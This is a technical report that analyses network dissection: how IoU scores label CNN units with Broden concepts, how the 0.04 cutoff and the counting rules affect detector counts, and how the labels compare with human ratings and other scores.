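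The method also compares scores from different sets of images when it chooses a label. An IoU of 0.06 for a texture and an IoU of 0.05 for an object may come from sets with no images in common.

### How the code counts the pixels

The released code first stores a list of entries for each image. Each entry contains a unit, a label and the number of pixels they share. The same list holds the size of each mask: an entry with −1 in place of the label gives the unit's total number of active pixels in the image, and one with −1 in place of the unit gives the label's total. A script called makeresult.py then computes the scores in four steps:

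1. Add the shared pixels of each unit and label over all images. The code calls this total ti.
2. Add the pixels of each label over all images (tg).
3. For each image, find the categories that have at least one label there, and add each unit's active pixels to its totals for those categories only. This gives each unit a separate number of active pixels for each category (tc).
4. Calculate ti / (tc + tg − ti) for each unit and label. The code adds 10⁻²⁰ to the denominator so that it never divides by zero.

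The denominator subtracts ti because tc and tg both include the shared pixels. Only tc needs the category restriction, since an image without the label adds nothing to ti or tg. A comment beside the calculation contains the unrestricted version, which counts all of the unit's active pixels.

The third step relies on primary categories, which can weaken the restriction slightly. Suppose "mirror" is an object in ADE20K and a material in OpenSurfaces, and covers more area as an object. Its primary category is then object, so an OpenSurfaces photograph with a labelled mirror counts as having an object label. The unit's active pixels in that photograph enter its score for every object, including "lamp", even if nobody labelled the lamps in the photograph. How often this happens depends on how many words OpenSurfaces shares with the object labels.

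The restriction also applies to whole images, so it does not help with gaps inside an image, such as a region of an OpenSurfaces photograph that has no material label. Bau and colleagues considered a finer rule that would ignore active pixels without any label in the category. The code has a switch for this rule, but it is off, and the only explanation in the code is a comment that the rule "does not work that well".

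One likely problem with the finer rule is that it would ignore too many errors, because most pixels in a typical photograph belong to no labelled part. If a unit were active on 1,000 pixels of legs and 50,000 pixels of sky, the rule would ignore the sky and make the unit look like a precise leg detector.

### A worked example

Suppose a unit is active on 300,000 pixels in the images that count for a concept. The concept covers 1,000,000 pixels in those images, and 90,000 pixels belong to both masks.

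| Pixels | Number |
|---|---|
| In both masks | 90,000 |
| Active, but outside the concept | 210,000 |
| In the concept, but not active | 910,000 |
| In either mask | 1,210,000 |

The IoU is 90,000/1,210,000, or 0.074, which is above the cutoff of 0.04.

Zhou and colleagues describe IoU as the accuracy with which a unit detects a concept, but it differs from ordinary accuracy, which is the share of pixels the unit gets right. If the images contain 60 million pixels, the unit is wrong on 210,000 + 910,000 = 1,120,000 of them and right on 98.1%. A unit that never activated would be wrong only on the 1,000,000 concept pixels and right on 98.3%. The inactive unit therefore has the higher ordinary accuracy, because most pixels belong to neither mask. IoU excludes these pixels, and the inactive unit scores 0.

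### Precision and recall

Two simpler measures show what kind of mistakes a unit makes. Precision (P) is the share of the unit's active pixels that lie on the concept. Recall (R) is the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit is active. In the example, precision is 90,000/300,000, or 0.30, and recall is 90,000/1,000,000, or 0.09.

IoU depends only on these two numbers. If I is the number of shared pixels, the unit has I/P active pixels and the concept has I/R pixels, so

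IoU = I / (I/P + I/R − I) = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1)

For the example, this gives 1/(3.33 + 11.11 − 1), or 0.074, as before. IoU can never exceed the lower of precision and recall. If the unit dropped all 210,000 of its wrong pixels, its precision would rise from 0.30 to 1, but its IoU would rise only to 0.09, because it would still miss 91% of the concept's pixels.

Very different units can therefore have the same score. Each row below describes a unit with an IoU of 0.074 for a concept that covers 1,000,000 pixels.

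| Precision | Recall | Active pixels | Shared pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.138 | 0.138 | 1,000,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.09 | 0.30 | 3,330,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.074 | 1 | 13,400,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first unit is active only on the concept but covers very little of it. The last unit covers all of the concept, but 93% of its active pixels lie outside it. A researcher who wants to know what a strong response indicates needs the precision, which IoU alone does not provide.

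For each unit and each of the six categories, the code's results file lists the best label, its IoU, and the numbers of label pixels, active pixels and shared pixels. Dividing the shared pixels by the active pixels gives the precision, and dividing them by the label pixels gives the recall.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, write the IoU denominator in another way that is useful for comparing concepts. They add the unit's active pixels to the "extras", which are the concept's pixels where the unit is not active. In their six-pixel example, the unit is active on the first three pixels. One concept covers pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6, so it shares two pixels with the unit and has two extras, for an IoU of 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. Another covers pixels 1, 2 and 4. It also shares two pixels but has only one extra, so its IoU is 2/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

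In this example, the number of active pixels is the same for both concepts, so only the shared pixels and the extras affect which one scores higher. La Rosa and Gilpin's formula has no category restriction, so this holds for any two concepts. In the original method, it holds only for concepts of the same category, because the number of active pixels it counts differs between categories.

### How area limits the score

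Two masks of very different sizes can't have a high IoU, even if one lies entirely inside the other. Suppose the activation mask covers a share q of the pixels in the images that count, and the concept covers a share f of the same pixels. The masks can't share more pixels than the smaller one contains, and together they can't cover fewer pixels than the larger one. This gives

IoU ≤ min(f, q) / max(f, q)

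In the worked example, q is 300,000 out of 60 million, or 0.5%, and f is 1.67%. The unit could reach an IoU of at most 0.30, and its actual score of 0.074 is about a quarter of that.

This limit and the calculations that follow from it are original to this report. The method counts a share q = 0.5% of activations as on, so to pass the cutoff of 0.04, a concept must cover more than 0.04 × 0.5% = 0.02% of the pixels and less than 0.5%/0.04 = 12.5%.

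| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU at q = 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.025 |

A label mask in the 224-pixel version of Broden has about 12,500 positions. The limit on IoU is highest for concepts that cover about 0.5% of them on average, or about 63 positions per image. A concept with 0.02% coverage averages 2.5 positions per image.

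A published score also shows how large a concept's area can be, because the score can't exceed its limit. MIT CSAIL, where researchers developed the method, lists a conv5 unit with an IoU of 0.19 for "car" and another with 0.13 for "grass" on its results page *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. If q is 0.5% for both, cars cover at most 0.5%/0.19 = 2.6% of the pixels in the images with object labels, and grass at most 3.8%. A larger q would allow larger areas.

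### Colours, small parts and textures

Colours are the clearest example of concepts that cover too many pixels. Every pixel in Broden has exactly one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of all pixels. At q = 0.5%, the highest possible IoU for a colour of that size is 0.055, and a colour that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels can never pass the cutoff. If grey covers 20% of the pixels, a unit that is active only on grey has a precision of 1, but its recall and IoU are at most 0.025, so it does not count as a grey detector.

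A looser activation cutoff raises the maximum possible IoU for common colours. At τ = 0.04, the maximum for a colour that covers 20% of the pixels rises to 0.20. This helps explain why the painting and horse units that Zhou and colleagues examined had "brown" as their best match only at loose cutoffs.

Rarer colours can still pass the cutoff at the original setting. Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate the labels in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers. If the limit is right, the colour detectors that pass in those layers should mostly be labelled with less common colours. The results files for those layers would show whether they are.

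Small parts have the opposite problem. Suppose 20,000 images have part labels, which makes about 250 million label positions. A part can pass only if it covers more than 0.02% of these, or about 50,000 positions. The average part appears in 854 images, so it would need to cover about 59 positions in each, equivalent to a square about 15 pixels wide in the photograph. A part that covers only 20 positions in each of its 854 images, such as a small door handle, can reach an IoU of at most about 0.014. The method could not find a detector for it even if the unit's activation map were fine enough to outline every handle.

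The parts on another MIT CSAIL results page, *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, fit this pattern. The page covers a conv3 layer whose part detectors include units for heads (IoU up to 0.06), hair (0.06) and wheels (0.05). These parts are common, and they are often large in photographs of people, animals and vehicles.

A texture can score well even though its label covers a whole image, because only the texture photographs count towards its score. There are 47 textures, so the average texture covers about 2.1% of the pixels in these photographs, or somewhat more if many of them have several textures. At q = 0.5%, this limits the IoU to about 0.23. MIT CSAIL's conv3 page lists "grid" units with scores of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.08, well below this limit.

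By the same reasoning, the average of the 468 scene classes covers about 0.2% of the pixels in the images with scene labels, which limits its IoU to about 0.43. Area alone does not prevent the method from finding scene detectors. The greater obstacle is that a scene label covers the whole photograph, while a typical unit responds to a few objects in it.

### Why q differs between categories

The method sets τ for the whole dataset, but q applies only to the images of one category. A unit's active pixels may be concentrated in these images or almost absent from them. If a category's images make up a share s of the dataset and contain a share a of the unit's active pixels, then

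q = 0.5% × a/s

For colours, both shares are 1 because every image has colour labels, so q is always about 0.5%. It isn't exactly 0.5% because the enlargement step changes the mask's area. For the other categories, q can vary widely.

Texture photographs make up about 11% of Broden. If all of a unit's active pixels are in them, q is 0.5%/0.11, or 4.5%, and the limit for an average texture is 2.1/4.5, or about 0.47. If only 1% of the unit's active pixels are in texture photographs, q is 0.045% and the limit is about 0.02, so the unit can't count as a texture detector even if all those pixels are on the same texture. A unit that responds to stripes but is much more active on other things may not be labeled a stripe detector for this reason.

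For objects, the range of q is narrower because about half of the images have object labels. The highest possible q is therefore about 1%, which doubles the largest area a detectable object can cover, from 12.5% to 25%. If sky covered 15% of the pixels in these images, a sky unit whose active pixels were spread evenly over Broden could reach an IoU of 0.033, while a unit active only in the images with object labels could reach 0.067. The two units might respond to sky equally well and differ only in how much sky appears in the other half of the dataset.

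For any label in the results file, a researcher can calculate the highest possible IoU by dividing the smaller of the label and active pixel counts by the larger. A score of 0.035 with a limit of 0.038 means that the smaller mask lies almost entirely inside the larger one. If the activation mask is smaller, the unit is precise but covers too little of the concept to count as a detector. If the label mask is smaller, the unit covers nearly all of the concept, but most of its active pixels lie elsewhere. A score of 0.05 with a limit of 0.9 means that the masks are similar in size but overlap little.

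The limit is less useful for correcting the score. If a unit had only one active pixel in the relevant images and that pixel lay on a road, its IoU for "road" would equal its limit, so dividing each score by its limit would give this unit a perfect score.

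## Deciding when a unit counts as a concept detector

Network dissection computes an IoU for each unit with every concept in Broden. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. For example, a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for "car" and 0.05 for "wheel" counts only as a car detector.

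### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 requires only low precision and recall. If both equal p, the IoU is p/(2 − p), which reaches 0.04 when p is about 7.7%. For example, two squares of 100 by 100 pixels have an IoU just above 0.04 if they overlap in a corner of 28 by 28 pixels.

If precision is higher, the unit needs less recall, and vice versa:

| Precision | Recall needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
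|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 4% | 100% |

A unit with a precision of 10% and a recall of 7% therefore counts as a detector, although 90% of its active pixels fall outside the concept.

### The score that chance would produce

A low cutoff can still be meaningful if unrelated masks score much lower. Suppose a unit is active on a share q of the pixels, a concept covers a share f, and the two have nothing to do with each other. They overlap on a share qf of the pixels on average, so the expected IoU is about

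qf / (q + f − qf)

This expected score is always smaller than both q and f. With the original setting of q = 0.5%, it is 0.0025 for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, 0.004 for one that covers 2% and 0.0048 for one that covers 10%. It stays below 0.005 for concepts of any size, so the cutoff is at least eight times the expected score.

The margin is smaller when a unit's active pixels are concentrated in one category's images. If a unit is active only in texture photographs, q rises to about 4.5% in those images, and the expected IoU with an average texture is about 0.015, more than a third of the cutoff.

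A looser activation threshold also narrows the margin between the IoU cutoff and the score expected by chance. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues kept the 4% IoU cutoff but counted the top 1% of activations as on, which doubles the maximum IoU expected by chance to 0.01. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), which used network dissection to study images altered to fool a classifier, describes a threshold at the top 5%, possibly a mistake for 0.5%. At 5%, a unit would have an expected IoU of 0.04 with an unrelated concept that covers 17% of the pixels, and larger concepts would pass by chance.

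### The best of a thousand scores

The formula gives the average score for one unrelated concept, but the method reports the best score among more than a thousand concepts, which is usually well above that average.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a unit's chance scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.003. The best of 1,197 independent scores would then average 0.023, almost eight times as much. In a layer of 256 units, about one unit in every two layers would pass 0.04 by chance, but if the average score were 0.004, about 14 units per layer would. The gap between these figures shows that theory alone isn't enough to determine how many detectors are accidental. Neither figure is a forecast, because real concepts overlap and most are small.

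A shuffled control would measure this directly. It works as follows:

1. Compute the activation masks as usual.
2. Pair each image's activation masks with the label masks of another image, chosen at random from the same source dataset so that both have the same kinds of label.
3. Recompute every IoU, keep each unit's best label and count the units above 0.04.
4. Repeat with new random pairings and average the counts.

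Shuffling preserves the size and shape of every mask and the number of concepts, but breaks the link between what an image shows and where the unit responds. If a layer had 100 detectors and the shuffled version averaged 5, about 5% of the detectors could be accidental. Shuffling also helps identify units that respond to a location. A unit active at the top of every photograph would overlap with "sky" even after shuffling, so its score would be attributed to chance. Shuffling can't show whether a label is right, since a unit that responds to everything bright might easily beat the shuffled scores for "lamp".

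Neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues describe a shuffled control, but they used related checks. Bau and colleagues scored snapshots of an AlexNet during training and found that object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each. The dataset and scoring were the same for every snapshot, so the procedure alone does not seem to produce many object and part labels. The evidence is weaker for textures and colours, which a network may match earlier or by accident.

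In the rotation experiment, a different kind of control, about a fifth of the unique detectors in conv5 remained, because a random mixture of useful units still carries information about images. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the count fell in both. In the two networks without a final activation function that Godfrey and colleagues tested, random directions passed the 0.04 cutoff at least as often as single units did, though both networks had far fewer passing units to begin with. Passing the cutoff is therefore evidence that a direction in the layer relates to a concept, but not that the network has a unit dedicated to that concept.

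### One layer at four cutoffs

MIT CSAIL's published results for the conv5 layer of an AlexNet list the best label and score for each of the 256 units. The page seems to describe a late training snapshot, at about 1.2 million iterations, whereas Bau and colleagues trained their baseline network for 300,000. It counts 102 of the units as detectors, covering 64 concepts. Of these, 53 match objects, 35 textures, 8 scenes, 3 parts, 2 materials and 1 a colour.

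The page rounds scores to two decimals, so a score listed as 0.05 may be slightly above or below 0.05. The table therefore gives ranges for some cutoffs.

| IoU cutoff | Units that pass | Share of the layer | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 102 | 40% | 64 |
| 0.05 | 65 to 90 | 25% to 35% | 45 to 57 |
| 0.10 | 14 to 16 | 5% to 6% | 13 or 14 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |

The highest-scoring unit matches "car" with an IoU of 0.19, and the next best matches snowy mountains with 0.14. Raising the IoU cutoff from 0.04 to 0.05 removes between 12% and 36% of the detectors.

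The scores have no natural gap at 0.04. The page lists 59 units at 0.02, 57 at 0.03, 28 at 0.04, 25 at 0.05 and 23 at 0.06. Of the 28 units listed at 0.04, 12 pass and 16 fall just short, including units for "lamp", "floor" and "sky". A cutoff of 0.03 would raise the number of detectors to between 118 and 175.

Even the worst-matched units have a best score of 0.01 after rounding, so at least 0.005. That is above the expected score for any single unrelated concept at the original setting. These units may have weak real preferences, or they may match nothing and reach this score only because it is the highest of many.

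### Whether the cutoff affects comparisons

Bau and colleagues used the counts mainly to compare networks, and they claim that the ranking of networks stays the same at other cutoffs. Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in the journal version, but neither paper reports counts at any other cutoff to support it.

Changing the IoU cutoff could plausibly leave the ranking of networks by detector count unchanged, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose network A has 100 units that each score 0.05 and network B has 60 that each score 0.12. A has more detectors at a cutoff of 0.04, and B has more at 0.10. The ranking stays the same only if one network has more units than the other above every cutoff being considered.

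Readers can test whether changing the IoU cutoff changes how networks rank by number of detectors. The repository that Bau and colleagues released includes result files for five networks, two ResNet-152s and three AlexNets, with the best label and score in each category for every unit. The cutoff is a single number in the script that reads these files, so recounting the detectors at 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10 would take little work.

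*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied network dissection to networks that read chest X-rays, using the 0.04 cutoff, and also argued that the comparison between models matters more than the counts. Its concepts included eight diseases, marked with rectangular boxes in one of its datasets. With so few concepts, a unit has far fewer chances to pass by accident than with Broden, but the boxes also include healthy tissue, which limits the score of a unit that responds only to the diseased area. The 0.04 cutoff therefore means something different here, though comparing two models scored the same way may still be sound.

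### Freiesleben's objections

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) disputes the view that networks store human concepts in single units. In his account, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it affects how the network handles that concept. He calls network dissection impressive "in its story but not in its details".

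He objects that the cutoff is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. The best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. He notes that even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". He adds that overlap does not show whether the network uses a unit.

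The chance calculation shows that unrelated masks would usually score far below 0.04, which partly answers the complaint about low scores. Freiesleben also summarises the standard as highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases", but the score is not a percentage of cases. A unit with an IoU of 0.04 may have all of its active pixels on the concept.

An IoU of 0.3 is also better than it sounds. The segmentation model that supplied the label masks in the 2020 study averaged only about 0.23 on objects. This comparison favours the units, since it compares a few of the best with the model's average over all classes, but no one trained the units to outline anything. The airplane unit in the same study recognised airplanes well with an IoU of only 0.09. That is still more than twice the 0.04 cutoff, so it doesn't show that units at the cutoff are good detectors.

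The cutoff of 0.04 is a convention, and there is no comparable reply to the complaint that it is unexplained. Chance scores give a reason to avoid a very low cutoff, but not a reason to prefer 0.04 to 0.03 or 0.06, and the conv5 scores have no break that would suggest a cutoff.

A layer of 256 units with one label each can cover at most 21% of Broden's 1,197 concepts, and the conv5 list covers 5%. This low coverage is a weak objection to the method because it doesn't show that the matches are wrong. A missing concept may be one that the network never learned, one that it spreads over several units, or one too small to pass the cutoff. Low coverage is a stronger objection to the broad view that Freiesleben attacks, that networks generally store the concepts they know in single units. Bau and colleagues did not claim this, since they expected concepts to align with combinations of units.

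Several units can detect the same concept, as the 37 airplane units do. These units need not be duplicates, because Zhou and colleagues found that units with the same object label respond to different appearances. The number of units for a concept is also a poor guide to their quality. Across the object classes in ResNet-152, the correlation between the number of units for a class and their average IoU was only 0.08.

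The objection about use is the most serious, and later experiments partly answer it. Freiesleben cites a 2018 study in which removing units lowered accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units from VGG-16 in groups. Setting the four units most important for recognising ski resorts to zero, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Removing the 20 most important of the 512 units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene classes hardly changed. When they removed each class's 20 most important units, accuracy at telling that class from the others averaged 53.0% over all 365 classes.

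However, the researchers chose these units for their effect on a class, not their IoU, although units important to more classes tended to have higher IoU scores. Their experiment on an image generator is closer to the test that Freiesleben asks for, because they chose the units by IoU. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area of trees in 10,000 pictures fell by 53.3%. The labels picked out units that the generator uses to draw trees, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute too.

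### Detectors and unique detectors

Bau and colleagues report both the number of detectors in a layer, which counts units, and the number of unique detectors, which counts concepts. In the conv5 list, six units match "grass", so they add six detectors but only one unique detector. Because of repeats like this, 102 units cover only 64 concepts. The 64 includes "skyscraper" twice, once as an object and once as a scene, so the list contains 63 different words.

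Counting unique detectors prevents a layer from scoring well by repeating one concept, but it favours layers with many units, because each additional unit is another chance to match a new concept. The table shows this for invented layers in which every unit has the same 40% chance of passing the cutoff, and those that pass are equally likely to match any of 100 concepts.

| Units in the layer | Expected unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
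|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 512 | 87 | 17% |
| 768 | 95 | 12% |
| 2,048 | 100 | 5% |

The widest layer has the most unique detectors, although its units are no better than those in other layers. Dividing this count by the number of units overcorrects, because a wide layer has fewer new concepts left for its additional units to detect.

Zhou and colleagues' ranking of networks depends on how they count detectors. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG has the highest ratio of unique detectors to units. They prefer the raw number because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts, which is a reasonable aim. Still, a ranking that is stable across cutoffs can change with the counting rule.

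To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from an AlexNet, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Accuracy was about 0.5% lower than in the standard network, but the numbers of detectors and unique detectors both rose substantially. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help to classify scenes. The table suggests that the layer may also have already matched most of the concepts that Broden and the cutoff allow.

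A fairer comparison would draw the same number of units, for example 256, at random from each layer, count the unique detectors among them, and average the counts over many draws. Ecologists use this approach to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

### Counting rules in the released code

The 2017 paper gives each unit one label, but the MATLAB script in the repository counts a unit in every category where its best score exceeds 0.04. A unit with an IoU of 0.10 for "grass" and 0.05 for "green" counts only as a grass detector under the paper's rule, but the script counts it as both an object detector and a colour detector.

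The script also computes a total for unique detectors, apparently incorrectly, by adding up the number of detectors in each category without removing repeated concepts. A disabled line of code beside it adds up the unique counts instead. The charts are unaffected because the script that draws them adds up the unique counts itself, but anyone who reads the total from the saved file will get the wrong number.

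Three invented units show how much the rules can differ:

| Unit | Best object | Best texture | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | grass (0.10) | below 0.04 | green (0.05) |
| B | grass (0.07) | below 0.04 | below 0.04 |
| C | window (0.05) | chequered (0.06) | below 0.04 |

The paper's rule gives three detectors and two unique detectors, "grass" and "chequered". The chart script counts four unique detectors because it also includes "window" and "green". The faulty total is five. All three numbers come from the same scores and cutoff.

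Later code uses other cutoffs. A program in the same repository that plots the share of units in each category counts only the top label but has a default cutoff of 0.05. A later PyTorch package for network dissection also uses 0.05, and it requires the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy, which is 0 for unrelated masks, to exceed 0.01. This second condition matters when masks are large. Two unrelated masks that each cover 10% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.053, which passes the 0.05 cutoff, but their ratio is close to 0. For masks that cover 0.5% of the pixels, as in the original setting, the condition changes little, because a pair with an IoU of 0.05 has a ratio of about 0.016.

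Some researchers label units without applying the cutoff. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) cites the value of 0.04 and reports how many units pass it, but its main experiments group units by their best label regardless of its score. Doing this with the conv5 list would label the 154 units that failed the cutoff, or 60% of the layer. Such labels may be acceptable for sorting all the units into groups, but they are not evidence that a unit detects anything.

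### Making counts comparable

The details of the activation cutoff and the enlargement step affect the counts, and so do several choices at this last stage. A report that gives a number of detectors should state:

- the IoU cutoff, and any second condition
- the number of concepts and categories the units could match, since a larger vocabulary gives each unit more chances to pass
- whether each unit has one label or one per category, and how the count treats a word that appears in two categories
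- the number of units in the layer, the number that pass and the number of distinct concepts they match
- the number of units that pass in a shuffled control

Publishing each unit's best label and unrounded score would be even better, because readers could then apply any cutoff or counting rule. A layer of 256 units would need a file of only 256 lines.

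## Testing the labels against human judgement and other scores

A unit's mask can overlap a label mask more than chance would usually allow, and so score above the IoU cutoff, even if people would not accept the label as a description of the unit. Bau and colleagues therefore asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the labels, and later researchers compared IoU with other ways of scoring labels.

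### The rating study

The study covered the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs in 205 categories. Zhou and colleagues describe its steps:

1. The researchers started from the phrases of the 2014 study, in which three workers described each unit and stated how confident they were. They kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the workers disagreed.
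2. Raters judged whether each phrase was a valid description. The researchers called the units whose phrases passed "interpretable" and dropped the others.
3. For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, together with a word or short phrase. They answered yes or no to whether it described most of the highlighted patches.

In the third step, the researchers randomly mixed phrases from the 2014 workers with phrases from network dissection and did not tell the raters which were which.

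| Layer | Interpretable units | Dissection labels accepted | Human descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

Bau and colleagues concluded that the labels are comparable to human descriptions at the highest layer, although a gap of 20 percentage points remains there. They attribute the weak result in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures match good interpretations for only a minority of that layer's units.

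The journal version also gives the results by category. For conv5 they are:

| Category | Units | Dissection labels accepted | Human descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 67% | 100% |
| Texture | 23 | 39% | 96% |
| Material | 8 | 75% | 100% |
| Part | 16 | 75% | 88% |
| Object | 114 | 75% | 90% |
| Scene | 21 | 86% | 81% |

Zhou and colleagues call these figures average positive votes, while Bau and colleagues call them the portion of labels that raters found descriptive. The second description fits better because the percentages for small groups correspond to whole numbers of units. For example, 9 of 23 texture units is 39%, and 22 of 23 is 96%.

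Network dissection's labels are weakest for textures. Raters accepted the human description for 22 of the 23 texture units, so the units had a recognisable theme, but network dissection usually named a different one. One likely reason is that only the texture photographs count towards a texture's IoU, so raters may see strong responses on objects that the score ignored. Without the texture units, the acceptance rate for network dissection's labels in conv5 would be about 75% instead of 71%.

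Some of the other breakdowns are based on very few units. In conv4, raters accepted 89% of the material labels and 29% of the scene labels, but these groups contain only 9 and 14 units, respectively.

The last step left out the 62 conv5 units without an accepted human description, although network dissection finds a best label for every unit. The 71% therefore doesn't cover labels on units that people could not describe. The selection also favours the human descriptions, because each had already passed one vote before the raters voted on it again. The dissection labels were not filtered this way, so the study probably overstates the gap between the two.

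The study also does not test the 0.04 IoU cutoff. Its table does not separate labels by IoU, so readers cannot tell whether raters accepted high-scoring labels more often than low-scoring ones.

### Two disagreements

Bau and colleagues show examples in which the label and the human description differ. People associated one conv4 unit with horizontal lines, while the method labelled it "crosswalk". For another conv4 unit, people wrote "windows" and the method's label was the texture "chequered".

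The vocabulary explains the first case, since a crosswalk is a set of parallel painted bands and Broden has no class for horizontal lines.

Broden has a class for windows, so the second case needs another explanation. The windows of a large building form a grid that resembles a chequered pattern. If the unit responds to the grid, its activations will cover the walls between the windows as well as the glass, which lowers its IoU with "window". In the texture photographs, the whole image is labelled "chequered", so the same response falls entirely within the label. The unit could therefore score higher for the texture even if people looking at its top images would see only buildings.

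Either description could be right about what drives the unit. To decide, a researcher would need images that separate the two, such as a chequered tablecloth and a single window in a plain wall, and the unit's top images may not include any.

### What top images leave out

Raters in the 2017 study saw only the images that activated a unit most, so they could not check whether the label also fit the unit's weaker activations or whether the unit stayed inactive on other images of the concept. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that such images show only the extreme tail of a unit's activations, so a label that matches them well may not describe the unit's overall behaviour.

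When Zhou and colleagues rotated the conv5 layer at random, one of the resulting mixtures of units had top image patches that consistently showed heads, but its IoU with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. A rater would probably have accepted "head" as the label for both.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested how far top images can mislead. They recorded the responses of several thousand AlexNet units to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each unit, they measured the largest share of its 60 top images that belonged to one class, which imitates the 2014 procedure. They also looked for the class and activation threshold that best combined a high hit rate (the share of the class's images above the threshold) with a low false-alarm rate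 (the share of all other images above it).

The top-image measure gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. Gale and colleagues then examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Zhou and colleagues had identified as object detectors using network dissection, and found the same pattern. They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

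A unit's top images can all show the same concept even when the unit is a poor detector of it. Suppose 1,000 of a million photographs show a lamp, and a unit exceeds some threshold on 60% of the lamp photographs and 1% of the others. Then 600 lamp photographs and 9,990 others exceed the threshold, so only about 6% of the photographs above it show a lamp. The 60 photographs with the strongest responses could still all show lamps.

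Gale and colleagues' conclusion depends on a strict definition of a detector. In the AlexNet tests, they matched each unit with a single ImageNet class, so a unit that responded to dogs in general would raise a false alarm on every breed except one. Their finding is better evidence against the word "detector" than against the labels themselves, because a unit can respond most strongly to lamps without reliably detecting them. Some units come closer to the strict standard, such as the airplane unit in VGG-16, which told airplanes from other objects fairly reliably.

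### Rating images from the whole dataset

Raters can also judge images from a unit's full range of activations, but labelling every image in a dataset is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimated that it would cost about $600 for one unit and one description, with three raters per image. A random sample costs less, but most concepts are rare, so a small sample may contain no image of the concept.

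The procedure samples some images more often than others. A model that matches images with text first estimates which images show the concept. The procedure then favours images where both the estimate and the activation are unusually high, and weights each sampled image to correct for the uneven sampling. It reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer ratings.

The raters also made mistakes. For five units with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", nine workers judged each of 300 images, and about 13% of their answers were wrong. Such errors matter most for rare concepts. If 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, raters with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

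The researchers therefore combined the raters' answers using Bayes' rule, starting from a low probability that any given image shows the concept. If that probability is 1%, one "yes" raises it to only about 6%, while three out of three raise it to 75%. A simple majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The Bayesian method reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

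If raters in the 2017 study also had an error rate of 13%, one vote per label would reject a perfect description 13% of the time. The acceptance rates of 76% to 91% for the human descriptions would then be close to the highest possible. However, judging whether a phrase fits 15 patches may be easier or harder than judging whether one image shows a lizard.

### IoU among eighteen scores

Researchers have used many scores besides IoU and human ratings to decide whether a description fits a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, puts 18 of them into a common form. Each score compares two lists that have one entry per input. The first list gives the unit's activations, and the second marks whether each input shows the concept in the description.

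Evaluating a description can be treated as a classification problem in which the presence of the concept is used to predict whether the unit is active. Rating top images measures the share of active inputs that show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall, because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction. In network dissection, the label is the truth and the unit's activity is the prediction, so the same share is precision.

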